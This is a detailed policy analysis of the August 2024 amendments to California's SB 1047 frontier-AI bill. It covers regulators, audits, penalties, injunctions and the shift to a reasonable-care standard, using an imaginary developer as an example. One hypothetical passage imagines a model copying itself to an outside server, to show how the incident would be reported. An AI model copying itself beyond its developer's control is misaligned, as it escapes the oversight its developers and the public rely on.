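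Many journalists followed the first version. Crouse (2024) named the company in its headline, *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. Slashdot's *California Weakens Bill To Prevent AI Disasters Before Final Vote*, which reprints part of a TechCrunch report, credits "Anthropic and other opponents." Calvin disputed that kind of label, telling 80,000 Hours that Anthropic had been neutral. As a sponsor's lawyer, he had reason to stress this, but the letter supports his account. In it, Anthropic declined to support the July text but did not ask legislators to reject it.

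Anthropic is rightly credited with some of the changes. The clearest match with its letter is the new list of factors for judging reasonable care. Anthropic had asked for the quality of a developer's protocol to be one of them, and the enrolled bill lists it first, in almost the same words. The $10 million fine-tuning threshold and the publication of redacted protocols also follow the letter closely.

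Several groups may have prompted the other changes. Calvin's overview attributes the removal of the uniform pricing provision to start-ups and larger companies. Anthropic wanted the perjury clause removed, and so did investors, who had warned loudly that developers could go to prison. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* (2024) describes the amendments as an attempt to meet the needs of open-source developers, whom Anthropic's letter does not mention.

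Some changes also came from legislators and their staff. Calvin told The Cognitive Revolution that the rules for outside auditors came from the privacy committee and that the Appropriations Committee then made them more formal. Under the July text, the Division would issue nonbinding guidance to auditors. The August amendments required the Government Operations Agency to write binding regulations for them. Anthropic had not requested this new state power, which ran against the direction of its letter.

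## What replaced the Frontier Model Division?

The August amendments gave the Frontier Model Division's job of writing rules and guidance to the Government Operations Agency, which would have housed the Division, and its job of receiving developers' reports to the Attorney General. They left more than half of the Division's duties unassigned. MultiState's *California Committee Advances Major AI Legislation But with Changes*, a bulletin on state AI laws, called the loss of the new regulator the biggest change in the bill.

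Only two months earlier, legislators had strengthened the Division. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the June amendments gave it two new jobs, accrediting outside auditors and adjusting the computing thresholds. Because the Division could then decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it, the committee created the Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division and moved it out of the Department of Technology. The July text then dropped accreditation and limited the Division's role in audits to advising on how to conduct them.

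### Where the duties went

In the July text on LegiScan, Section 11547.6 of the Government Code gave the Division twelve duties. The table compares them with the enrolled bill. It has thirteen rows because one duty, which covered guidance on both safety and audits, takes two rows.

| The Division's duty in the July text | Where it went | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Review developers' certificates every year and publish a summary of findings | Attorney General, in part | Developers file statements, but nobody has to review them yearly or publish findings |
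| Advise the Attorney General on possible violations | Nowhere | |
| Issue safety guidance | Government Operations Agency | The Board must approve it |
| Issue guidance on audits | Government Operations Agency | Became binding regulations |
| Publish anonymized incident reports | Nowhere | Developers report to the Attorney General, who need not publish anything |
| Describe which AI incidents might justify a state of emergency, and possible responses | Nowhere | |
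| Appoint a committee to advise the Governor on declaring an AI emergency | Nowhere | |
| Appoint an open-source advisory committee | Nowhere | The Board keeps an open-source seat |
| Charge fees and pay them into a dedicated fund | Nowhere | The fund disappeared too |
| Propose model jury instructions | The bill itself, in part | Became factors for judging reasonable care |
| Update the computing thresholds by regulation | Government Operations Agency | The Board must approve the update |
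| Review its guidance every two years | Government Operations Agency | Became a duty to issue guidance every year |
| Publish dollar thresholds adjusted for inflation | Nowhere | The thresholds still rise with inflation |

In his overview of the amendments, Calvin wrote that the Division's "three most important responsibilities", the thresholds, the safety guidance and the rules for auditors, had moved to the agency. The bill's text shows that all three did. It is debatable whether the Division's other responsibilities mattered less, particularly its duty to advise the Attorney General.

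The enrolled bill shifted some of the work of informing the public from the Division to developers. Under the July text, developers would have sent their full protocols to the Division, and the public would have relied on the Division's summaries and anonymized incident reports. The enrolled bill required developers to publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions for trade secrets, confidential information and public safety. The public would have had more documents to read, but no state office would have been required to explain them.

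The public would probably have learned less about incidents. Under the enrolled bill, California's public records law would not have applied to the protocols and audit reports that the Attorney General received. The bill had no such exemption for incident reports, so a journalist could have requested them, although the Attorney General might have found other legal grounds for refusing.

The enrolled bill kept some of the content planned for the Division's model jury instructions, which are standard wording that judges use to explain the law to jurors. The Division would have drafted instructions for the Judicial Council, which makes rules for California's courts and could have declined to adopt them. The draft had to address the quality of a developer's protocol, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated its model's risks. The enrolled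 bill made these points factors that are "relevant but not conclusive" in deciding whether a developer took reasonable care, and added whether the developer had followed its protocol. Anthropic had asked for such a list, but most of the ideas were already in the July text.

The open-source committee was mainly a concession to people the bill did not regulate. It would have written testing guidelines for open models that could not cause critical harm, and advised the legislature on incentives such as tax credits for developers of smaller open models. Removing it did not weaken the regulation of covered models. Removing the emergency committee was more serious, because the Governor could still declare an emergency but no longer had a body with a duty to say when an AI incident called for one.

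### The Board of Frontier Models

The August amendments eliminated the Division, which the Board would have directed. Instead, the agency's regulations and guidance under the bill would need the Board's approval to take effect. The enrolled bill assigns the drafting to the agency, although MultiState described the Board as issuing guidance and setting thresholds. The Board could block a rule, but nothing in the text lets it write a different one.

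The amendments also enlarged the Board from five members to nine.

| Who appoints | July text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Governor, with Senate confirmation | One member each from the open-source community, the AI industry and academia | One member each from the open-source community and the AI industry, and one expert each in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, in AI safety, and in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure |
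| Speaker of the Assembly | One member, with no set background | Two academics with expertise in AI |
| Senate Rules Committee | One member, with no set background | Two members, with no set background |

The Governor would have chosen a majority under either version, three of five or five of nine. The new seats were for people who knew about the disasters the bill was meant to prevent. Adding them also fulfilled Wiener's June promise to the privacy committee to flesh out the Board's structure and responsibilities.

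The Board's nine seats were apparently already in the bill when floor amendments added rules on independence, a week after the hearing. The evidence is the renumbering in the 22 August text, as shown on LegiPlex, a site that compares versions of bills. Members could not take instructions from anyone, hold a job that conflicted with their duties, or have a financial interest in an entity that the Board regulated. They could serve for at most eight consecutive years.

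These rules are in tension with other parts of the section. A member who could not take instructions would still serve "at the pleasure of" whoever appointed them, and could lose the seat for an unwelcome vote. The tension is greater for the industry seat, because an employee with shares in OpenAI or Google would almost certainly have had a forbidden financial interest once those companies trained covered models. The Governor would have had to find someone from a smaller company, or someone who had left the industry and sold their shares.

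### Binding rules and guidance

The bill would have required the agency to issue regulations on the computing thresholds and on audits by 1 January 2027, and every year after that. These regulations would have had the force of law.

The agency could change who the bill covered by adjusting the computing threshold, but only the legislature could lower the $100 million cost threshold. For example, a model trained with 5×10^25 operations at a cost of $120 million would at first have fallen below the threshold of 10^26 operations, but the bill would have covered it if the agency had lowered that threshold to 10^25. A start-up that spent $40 million on training would have stayed outside the bill in either case. The agency could also adjust the computing threshold for fine-tuning.

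In setting the thresholds, the agency had to consider how much computing power had gone into models already identified as dangerous, similar thresholds in federal law, and comments from academics, industry, government and the open-source community. The July text had given the Division much the same task, but for models that posed the "greatest risk" of critical harm rather than "significant risk." A model can pose a significant risk without being among the riskiest, so the agency arguably had more room to extend the law. If the agency missed the deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in place.

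By contrast, developers had to "consider" the agency's safety guidance, along with industry best practices and guidance from federal bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but did not have to follow it. If the agency advised developers to have outside biologists test whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, Larkspur, the imaginary developer, could read the advice, decide that its own biologists can do the work, and record its reasons. That would meet its duty to consider the guidance. But if someone later used the model to make a weapon, the Attorney General could cite the rejected advice as evidence that Larkspur had not taken reasonable care, and a court would decide how much weight to give that evidence.

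Auditors, by contrast, would have had to follow the agency's rules. If the agency had forbidden them to own shares in the companies they audited, an auditor who knowingly owned such shares would have broken the law, whatever the reason.

The difference is a little less clear in the bill's text than in these examples. The agency's guidance could include "more specific components of, or requirements under," developers' duties, and a cautious company lawyer would probably treat anything labeled a requirement as mandatory. The phrase was almost unchanged from the July text, which also required developers only to consider the Division's guidance. The agency's guidance had to be consistent with that of NIST and the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, a federal body that studied the risks of advanced models. The agency could therefore go beyond federal advice but not contradict it, and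 Anthropic still had some misgivings about the agency's role.

### Why the audit rules became binding

It seems strange that a bill that had just lost its regulator gained a new set of regulations. Calvin's overview says, in the same words as the bill, that they are meant to ensure the "integrity, independence, efficiency, and effectiveness" of audits. It does not explain why nonbinding guidance had been good enough in July.

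The likeliest explanation is that outside auditors mattered more once the Division was gone, which gave the state good reason to control how they worked. Under the July text, a state office would have reviewed every developer's certificate each year, with the audit report attached from 2028. Under the enrolled bill, a private auditor might have been the only outsider with a duty to check a developer's compliance every year. The developer would have chosen and presumably paid that auditor, who would therefore have had a reason to be lenient. Calvin also expected audits to help stop companies from redacting too much of what they published.

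The change also restored some of what the privacy committee had wanted in June, when its amendments would have let only accredited auditors certify a developer. Binding rules are another way to keep out careless or overly accommodating auditors. The enrolled bill set civil penalties for auditors who intentionally or recklessly broke those rules, capped at $10 million in total for related violations.

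The bill required developers to hire auditors from 1 January 2026 but gave the agency until 1 January 2027 to issue the rules. The Board that had to approve those rules would not have had its members until 2026. The first auditors might therefore have had no guidance beyond the bill's general instruction to follow "best practices for auditors."

### Was the new arrangement more predictable, or just weaker?

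Critics had feared that the Division would have a vague mandate and issue unpredictable opinions. Calvin attributed its removal to stakeholders who worried about "excessive institutional overhead." On this view, the amendments removed a regulator that might have kept imposing new requirements on AI companies.

The text supports this only in part. The July text let the Division make regulations only on the computing thresholds, and the privacy committee had described even that discretion as "considerably constrained." The enrolled bill let the agency make regulations on thresholds and audits. It still required the agency to write safety guidance, now every year, and still created a board of political appointees, which a later analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes as "a new state agency." Someone who feared what the state might require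 of developers had at least as much reason to worry about the written powers in late August as in July.

The amendments did remove an office devoted to frontier AI that might have collected fees from the companies it oversaw. An office like that may well try to expand its work, so the critics' concern had some merit. But the July text limited the office's fees to its costs, and the legislature controlled the money.

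The opposite complaint was that the state had given up the staff it needed to make the law work. The Los Angeles Times reported that some believed the August changes weakened the bill, though it was describing the amendments as a whole. Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) noted that enforcement would continue through the Attorney General's office. That is true, but the Division was meant to tell the Attorney General when there might be a reason to take a developer to court, and the enrolled bill did not assign that job to anyone.

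If Larkspur had reported that one of its models had copied itself to an outside server, the report would have gone to the Division under the July text. The Division would have had to publish an anonymized version and advise the Attorney General on possible violations. It also would have written the safety guidance, so it could have warned other developers in the next edition. Under the enrolled bill, the report would have gone to the Attorney General, whose lawyers might not have understood its technical significance. Nothing would have required them to send it to the Government Operations Agency.

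This separation is the most serious weakness of the new arrangement. The agency had to decide which models were dangerous enough to cover and what precautions to recommend, but the compliance statements and incident reports went to a different part of the state government. The July text had required the Division to use what it learned from developers' certificates when it revised its guidance, but the enrolled bill has no equivalent requirement. The agency could have read the redacted protocols and audit reports that developers published, and the Attorney General might have shared the rest, but the bill didn't require either of them to do so.

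Without the fees, the agency would have had to fund the work from its ordinary budget. Staff had expected the work to cost millions of dollars a year when it was assigned to the Division. Civil penalties would have gone into a fund for the Attorney General's law enforcement work, with none set aside for writing rules.

There are two reasons not to overstate the loss. First, the July text did not require anyone in the Division to know about AI, and the state might have struggled to hire AI experts at public salaries, whereas the enrolled bill reserved at least five of the Board's nine seats for people with expertise in weapons, cybersecurity or AI. Second, the Attorney General could have hired outside experts for a lawsuit and asked the court to make the developer pay the costs.

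Still, experts who approve rules cannot replace staff who read every incident report, and a lawsuit comes late. The second complaint is stronger because the August amendments kept most of the state's power to write rules and guidance but removed much of what would have helped it use that power well.

### The new plan for CalCompute

The amendments also changed the plan for CalCompute, the public computing cluster. The July text required the Department of Technology to hire consultants to create it, with a primary focus on research into the safe deployment of large AI models and on fair access to innovation. The enrolled bill would have set up a 14-member consortium inside the Government Operations Agency to draw up only a plan for the cluster. The agency's secretary would have chosen eight members, and the leaders of the Senate and the Assembly three each, from groups that included universities,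 national laboratories, labor organizations, consumer advocates and technical experts.

The consortium had to report to the legislature by 1 January 2026 on what the cluster would cost, who might pay for it, who should run it and who should be able to use it. The amendments also broadened the aims, replacing the July text's emphasis on research into safe deployment with the goal of AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable."

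Calvin said CalCompute would move to the University of California and support academic and open-source research there. The bill directs the consortium only to make "reasonable efforts" to place the cluster at the university "to the extent possible." If the cluster went there, the university could accept private donations for it. Wiener had promised the privacy committee in June that he would find a place for CalCompute in the state's university system, so this part of the redesign was under way well before the suspense file hearing.

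As in the July version of the bill, none of it would have started until the legislature funded it in a state budget. The next regular budget was due in the middle of 2025, which could have left the consortium about six months to write its report.

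## When could the Attorney General still act before harm occurred?

The enrolled bill made the Attorney General the only official who could sue under SB 1047. Before any harm occurred, the Attorney General could ask a court to order a developer to follow any of the bill's rules, but could seek the largest penalties only for a breach that created an imminent risk. The July text had allowed large penalties for any breach, but court orders only when a model had already caused harm or was about to.

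### The enforcement clause before and after

Both versions put enforcement in Section 22606 of the Business and Professions Code. The table compares the July text, from LegiScan, with the enrolled bill.

| | July text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | Attorney General, and the Labor Commissioner over some employee protections | Attorney General |
| Main civil penalty | Any breach from 1 January 2026 | A breach from that date that caused death, bodily harm, harm to property or theft, or constituted an imminent risk |
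| Limit on that penalty | 10 percent of the cost of computing power, then 30 percent | The same |
| Injunctions and declaratory relief | Only for a model that had caused such harm or constituted an imminent risk | No condition in the bill |
| Orders named in the clause | Modify, shut down or delete the model | None |
| Cloud operators | Main penalty | Separate, much smaller penalty |
| Auditors | No specific penalty | Separate penalty |
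| Retaliation against employees | Main penalty | Labor Code penalty |
| Damages, legal fees and other relief | Available | Available |

In July, the bill limited injunctions with a condition. In August, the drafters moved that condition, in nearly the same words, to the paragraph on penalties and shortened the paragraph on injunctions to "Injunctive or declaratory relief."

The marked-up text on CalMatters shows that all of this entered the bill on 19 August. The legal news site LexBlog reported that the floor amendments of 22 August appeared to change only the composition of the Board of Frontier Models, and the enforcement clause did not change again.

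Moving the condition also changed it from a test of what the model had done to a test of what the breach had done. Suppose an attacker uses Larkspur's model to wreck a power station, and Larkspur has also filed its annual compliance document two months late. Under the July text, the late filing alone could have led to a penalty. Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General would have needed a breach that caused the damage, and the late filing almost certainly did not cause it.

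The penalty clause required only bodily harm, harm to property or theft, which could fall far short of critical harm. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) gives a higher threshold, that the Attorney General could sue only once critical harm was imminent or had occurred. If Larkspur's security fell short of the bill's requirements and thieves copied its model weights, the Attorney General could have argued that the breach had caused a theft. The wording supports that argument, though a court might have been reluctant to penalize a company for a theft it had suffered.

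### The size of the penalty

If Larkspur had used $200 million of computing power instead of the $150 million in the earlier example, a court could have imposed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation and up to $60 million for a later one under either version of the bill. Salaries and other development costs would not have counted toward these limits.

Neither version had a rule for counting violations. If Larkspur wrote no protocol, ran no safety tests and hired no auditor, a court might have treated this as one violation, with a penalty limit of $20 million, or as a first violation and two later ones, with a combined limit of $140 million.

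The limit would have been much lower for some companies that fine-tuned other developers' models. A company that spent $12 million on fine-tuning could have become a developer under the enrolled bill, and 10 percent of that is $1.2 million. The bill left it unclear whether the cost of training the original model would count too.

Adding the harm condition made the penalty a much weaker reason to follow the rules. Suppose a missing protocol has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to harm, and the Attorney General finds out about every breach. Under the July text, Larkspur could have expected a penalty of up to $20 million. Under the enrolled bill, it would have faced that penalty only one time in 100, for an expected cost of at most $200,000. The true difference in incentives is smaller, because under both versions a developer also risked having to pay damages after a disaster.

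Some summaries omitted the condition. The law firm Pillsbury listed the 10 and 30 percent penalties among its main takeaways as if they applied to violations in general.

### What counted as an imminent risk?

The bill did not define "an imminent risk or threat to public safety," although that phrase determined whether the state could seek the main penalty before harm occurred. Lawyers' summaries of the bill did little to clarify the phrase. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2024), for example, paraphrased it as "imminent threats to public safety" without discussing how soon or how likely the danger had to be.

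"Imminent" plainly describes the risk, but it is unclear whether it also describes the threat. If it does not, any threat to public safety would qualify, however distant. A court would probably have rejected that reading, because it would make the word "imminent" pointless. The June draft also used "an imminent threat to public safety" in a nearby provision, which suggests that the drafters meant "imminent" to cover both.

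The question is harder when a risk arises long before any harm. Suppose Larkspur lets anyone download a model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, and nobody has yet used it that way. The Attorney General could argue that the risk already exists because Larkspur cannot recall the copies. Larkspur could reply that no harm is about to occur. The bill's purpose supports the Attorney General's argument, although Larkspur's is closer to the ordinary meaning of "imminent."

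The breach itself also had to constitute the risk. Releasing a dangerous model, which the bill prohibited, fits that requirement far better than failing to write a protocol. Working without a protocol might make a disaster more likely, but the Attorney General would have struggled to argue that its absence was an imminent threat.

Some readers worried that the state would stretch the bill to cover lesser problems. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Guide to SB 1047* imagined Newsom seeing an image on X, calling it misinformation and a threat to democracy, and asking the Attorney General to shut down the chatbot Grok. The commenter did not see how the amended bill would prevent this.

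The wording offered companies some protection because the Attorney General would first have had to prove a breach of the bill. Its main safety duties concerned critical harm, so an offensive or misleading image would not have been enough. A hostile official could have looked for a procedural breach, such as a late report, but a judge would normally have ordered the company to file the report, not to withdraw its chatbot.

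### Four cases

The table applies both versions of the bill to Larkspur, assuming a first violation in 2026 or later and $200 million of computing power. Nobody has been harmed in the first three cases.

| Case | July text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Larkspur neither writes nor publishes a protocol | Penalty of up to $20 million, but no injunction | Injunction, but no main penalty |
| Larkspur falsely claims to have run the tests in its protocol | Penalty of up to $20 million if the claim also breaks another state law, but no injunction | Injunction, but no main penalty |
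| Larkspur unlawfully releases a dangerous model, and a group is about to use it to attack a water system | Penalty of up to $20 million and an injunction | The same, though the clause no longer names shutdown or deletion |
| The attack succeeds and causes $600 million of damage | Penalty of up to $20 million, an injunction and damages | The same, if Larkspur's breach caused the harm |

In the first case, under the July text, the Attorney General could have made Larkspur pay for having no protocol but, oddly, could not have used the injunction clause to make it write one. The court could also have granted "any other relief" it considered appropriate, but a judge might well have hesitated to use that general phrase to get around a specific limit.

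The enrolled bill would also have required developers to publish their protocols, a duty added in August. Under the July text, a company could have kept its protocol from the public if it filed it with the Frontier Model Division. A developer that ignored the new duty would have faced the bill's main penalty only if the breach caused harm or an imminent risk.

In the second case, both versions banned false or materially misleading statements about a protocol only if the statements also violated another state law, such as the one on unfair competition. The Attorney General could have sued under that other law anyway, because SB 1047 did not replace existing remedies. The August change removed a potentially much larger penalty, but the statements would still have been illegal.

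The two versions differ least after a catastrophe, when a $20 million main penalty would have been only about 3 percent of $600 million in damages.

### Court orders before harm

Several critics overlooked the new power to seek injunctions. Eleveld and Jaisimha (2024) wrote in *California SB 1047* that the Attorney General could sue only after a model had caused harm. They compared this to holding an offshore drilling company accountable for negligence only after an oil spill. The advocacy group Consumer Watchdog wrote that the Attorney General could seek an injunction only after an event, which is closer to the July rule than to the one that replaced it.

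Anthropic read this part of the bill more accurately. In its 21 August letter to Newsom, it warned that the Attorney General could enforce the entire bill through injunctions before any harm occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach." Anthropic wrote that the Attorney General "retains" this power, but the amendments had widened it.

Calvin, the sponsor's lawyer, said the change simplified the bill and brought it closer to existing California law. He wrote that the state's courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, so the bar is "high but reachable when truly necessary." On this view, the bill did not need its own harm condition because judges would already apply a similar one.

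The bar may have been lower for the state than Calvin suggested. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court set a rule for temporary injunctions that a government body seeks under a law that specifically allows them. If the government shows that it will probably win the case, courts presume that the public would suffer more without the order than the defendant would with it. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm. SB 1047 specifically allowed injunctions, so the Attorney General could probably have relied on this rule.

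If Larkspur had published a protocol with no tests of whether its model could help with biological weapons, the Attorney General could have argued that the developer had not taken reasonable care and asked a court to order better testing before release. The Attorney General could also have sought declaratory relief, a ruling that states what the law requires without ordering anyone to act. Because the field had few precedents, such a ruling could have helped other developers learn, before a disaster, what a court expected of them.

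But an injunction does not punish past behavior. Larkspur could have worked without a protocol for a year, written one when the Attorney General sued, and paid little more than legal costs. If it disobeyed a court order, it would have risked punishment for contempt. Injunctions would therefore have worked best against a developer the state was already watching. The Attorney General would have had to learn of breaches from audit reports, incident reports and employees, without the Division's advice.

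### Orders to shut down or delete a model

The July text explicitly allowed a court to order the modification, full shutdown, or deletion of a model and any derivatives under the developer's control. The enrolled bill named none of these orders. Calvin noted that it "no longer explicitly calls out full shutdown or deletion as remedies," which does not mean that it prohibited them.

A court could probably still have ordered a shutdown. The July text had listed shutdown orders only as examples of injunctions, and the enrolled bill still required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown and to consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. If a hospital network or power company depended on Larkspur's model, a judge would probably have considered that risk too.

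An order to delete the model would have been harder to obtain because deletion is irreversible and could destroy an asset worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Larkspur's lawyers could also have argued that the legislature deliberately removed deletion from the bill. A judge who feared misuse could instead have ordered Larkspur to stop using the model and secure the weights.

### Smaller penalties that did not require harm

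The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme technological risks, told journalists in its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) that developers would face no civil penalties without actual harm or an imminent risk. Morgan Lewis described the amended bill similarly. Both overlooked some smaller penalties that did not require either.

Cloud operators that failed to check customers or keep the required records could have faced a penalty of up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations. The July text had applied the main penalty to them too, so an operator that failed to identify Larkspur before renting it the computers could have owed up to $20 million, 400 times the new maximum for a first violation. The new penalty had no 2026 start date, though, so cloud operators might have faced penalties before developers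 did.

The same paragraph covered auditors, but it was carelessly drafted. In the final text that the California Legislature passed, it singled out breaches of paragraph (6) of the audit rules, which requires the developer to publish the auditor's report. The drafters presumably meant paragraph (7), which bans knowingly misrepresenting something in the report. The mistake may not have mattered much, because the clause also covered auditors who broke the other audit rules intentionally or recklessly. The penalty limit for an auditor's first violation was also unclear, because the $50,000 figure referred only to the rules for cloud operators.

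Developers could have faced a penalty even if no harm occurred, if they silenced employees or retaliated against them in a way that also broke the Labor Code. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* puts this penalty at $50,000, but the bill used the amount in the Labor Code, which was at most $10,000 per employee for each violation. That was a weak deterrent for a company that could afford to train a covered model. Under the July text, Larkspur could have faced up to $20 million for the same conduct.

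The amendments also removed the Labor Commissioner's power to sue under the bill. As the bill stood in July, the commissioner could have enforced the employee protections that overlapped with the Labor Code and sought the same remedies as the Attorney General. Anthropic had objected to these new powers in its July letter. Under the enrolled bill, the commissioner could still receive employees' reports and publish complaints, and employees could still ask a court for a temporary injunction. Existing labor law also remained in force. The change mattered mainly because employees could no longer turn to a second official to enforce the bill if their case did not interest the Attorney General.

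### The end of the perjury penalty

Until August, Larkspur's officer would have signed its certificate of compliance under penalty of perjury. The amendments removed that penalty and renamed the certificate a "statement of compliance". The officer still had to sign it and describe how they had checked the company's compliance.

Opponents had overstated the danger of the old perjury penalty. According to Brookings, Y Combinator promoted the idea that software developers could go to jail just for failing to anticipate misuse. But California can convict someone of perjury only if they willfully stated something they knew to be false. "Good faith mistakes are not perjury," Wiener replied. Brookings added that prosecutors rarely bring perjury charges and win convictions even more rarely, because intent is hard to prove.

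This suggests that the amendment would have changed little in practice, though Brookings also reported a concern that an ambitious prosecutor might use the perjury charge against a developer. A company can treat a civil penalty as a business expense. The perjury penalty had one advantage over every civil remedy in the bill because it threatened the officer personally with prison.

It is less clear what replaced the perjury penalty. Campus Technology reported that the bill now imposed only civil penalties for false statements to authorities. Brookings likewise referred to California's standard civil liability for lying in documents submitted to the government. But the enrolled bill contained no separate penalty for a developer's false statement of compliance. If the lie caused no harm or imminent risk, the Attorney General could have sought a correction under SB 1047 but would have needed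 another law to seek a penalty. Calvin wrote that the bill imposed "no new criminal liability," which does not rule out liability under existing criminal laws.

The Assembly's floor analysis of 22 August, available on CalMatters, still quoted the California Chamber of Commerce warning of "potential criminal liability," even though the clause behind that complaint had been removed.

### Was the penalty clause narrower than Anthropic's proposal?

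The enrolled bill allowed the main penalty before harm occurred only if the risk was imminent. Anthropic's (2024) proposal would have let the state act before any harm against developers that had no protocol or lied about one.

Calvin said the change responded to "concerns about premature enforcement," but he did not explain why it went further than Anthropic had asked. Those concerns were mostly about officials judging the quality of a developer's precautions while the science was still unsettled. The argument for limiting penalties was therefore weakest when a company had published nothing, because officials could see that without making a scientific judgment.

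In other respects, the clause was broader than Anthropic's proposal. Anthropic wanted early enforcement only against catastrophic risks, but the bill did not require the imminent risk to be catastrophic. Anthropic's plan for holding developers liable after harm also concerned catastrophes, while the bill allowed the main penalty for a breach that injured one person or damaged some property.

The injunction clause departed furthest from Anthropic's plan. Under that plan, Larkspur could have decided what to include in its protocol, and if the protocol was honest but inadequate, it would have faced the consequences after a catastrophe. The enrolled bill would have let the Attorney General go to court at once and argue that the protocol fell short of reasonable care.

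## How did the duties of AI developers change?

The August amendments kept most of the duties the July text gave Larkspur but changed the standard for many of them from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care." Several less-noticed changes made the bill stricter.

### From reasonable assurance to reasonable care

The July text from the California Legislature based a developer's duty on how confident anyone could be that its protocol would prevent an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The enrolled bill instead required protections that would fulfill the developer's "duty to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed such a risk. This standard concerned the developer's conduct, and a developer could take reasonable care without being confident of the outcome.

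The difference would have mattered most where the science was weak. Suppose nobody has a reliable way to test whether strangers could fine-tune a model to help with a biological weapon. Larkspur runs every test that experts recommend and finds nothing alarming, but it still cannot be confident that the model is safe. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have argued that Larkspur had no reasonable assurance and should not have started training. Under the enrolled bill, Larkspur could have replied that no developer in its position would have done more. That would have been a much better defense, though it might still have failed, because a reasonable developer that cannot measure a grave danger may decide to wait.

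The old standard, "reasonable assurance," required less than certainty, but it is unclear how much confidence would have been enough. In financial auditing, the term means a high but not absolute level of confidence, and a court might have borrowed that meaning. Many opponents assumed something stricter. Brookings describes a common claim that developers would have to prove that no possible use of a model could cause a catastrophe. Caltech researchers who opposed the bill called such proof "virtually impossible." According to Brookings, this misreading probably helped to get the standard removed.

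The drafters softened other duties to match. The July text required developers to implement reasonable safeguards, while the enrolled bill required them to take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. The final duty to make a model's actions traceable had two qualifications: developers had to "take reasonable care to ensure, to the extent reasonably possible," that people could trace them.

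Neither the July nor the August version of the ban on releasing dangerous models mentioned reasonable care. On the wording alone, a developer could have been careful at every stage and still have broken the law by releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. But the July version applied if there was an unreasonable risk that a model "can" cause or enable critical harm, and the August amendments changed "can" to "will." This put more weight on what was likely to happen than on what the model was able to do, which would have helped a developer with a very capable model and strong safeguards.

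### How much of this was already the law?

Reasonable care comes from negligence law. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, from Dean Ball's AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that everyone owes society a duty not to cause harm carelessly, and that courts decide what the duty requires in each case by asking what a "reasonable person" would have done. California's Civil Code has a general rule that makes people liable for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis of the bill.

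Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably prevent. If a $1 million test would cut the chance of a $500 million disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent, it would save $5 million in expected damage, and a developer that skipped it would look careless. If the test cut the chance by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would save $500,000, and the developer would have a fair excuse for skipping it. Nobody has such precise figures for catastrophic AI risks, so a court would have had to rely heavily on expert witnesses.

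AI developers already owe a duty of reasonable care to everyone their work foreseeably puts at risk, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. If they carelessly develop, store or release a model that injures people or damages property, they may have to pay for the harm. The amended bill could therefore seem to restate existing law. *Guide to SB 1047* calls reasonable care the common-law default and stresses that nobody has to "prove" anything. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, welcomed the bill's duty of care as a step toward scrutinizing the people who build AI systems, but said courts did not need to wait for legislation to allow negligence claims.

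This argument is right about the standard of care but not about the rest of the bill. A negligence lawsuit normally requires an injured person, but SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek an injunction to enforce reasonable care before anyone was harmed. The bill would also have required developers to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor, which general negligence law does not.

Existing law was also less settled than the word "restated" suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that lawyers have struggled to bring negligence claims over software because the standard of care is hard to define. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes that courts extend negligence law to some economic and emotional injuries caused by AI models, and that they borrow the malfunction doctrine from product liability law,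 which lets a court infer a defect from the way a product failed. A statute that spelled out what care involved would have answered some of the open questions. THE Journal's *Anthropic Offers Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that Anthropic counted this among the bill's benefits.

Some supporters thought the amendments had weakened the bill too much. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, complained in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that it could no longer protect the public against "obvious negligence that might likely lead to great harm." Marcus also doubted the reasonable care standard, while admitting to not being a lawyer. Marcus overlooked injunctions in the complaint about negligence. The doubt about the standard is stronger, because what counts as reasonable depends partly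 on what other careful people do, and in a young industry where every company is in a hurry, even careful developers might do little.

SC Media, a cybersecurity news site, quoted another critic, who asked about reasonable care, "Who evaluates this? A government board?" Larkspur would have judged its own care first, and its auditor would have checked that judgment every year. If the Attorney General sued, a court would have decided whether Larkspur had taken reasonable care. The Board of Frontier Models would not have ruled on individual developers.

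The new standard probably weakened the main duty. How much depends on how a court would have interpreted "reasonable assurance," which no court ever had to do.

### What a court would have weighed

The enrolled bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
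- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

None of the four was conclusive, so a court could have given them different weights or considered other evidence.

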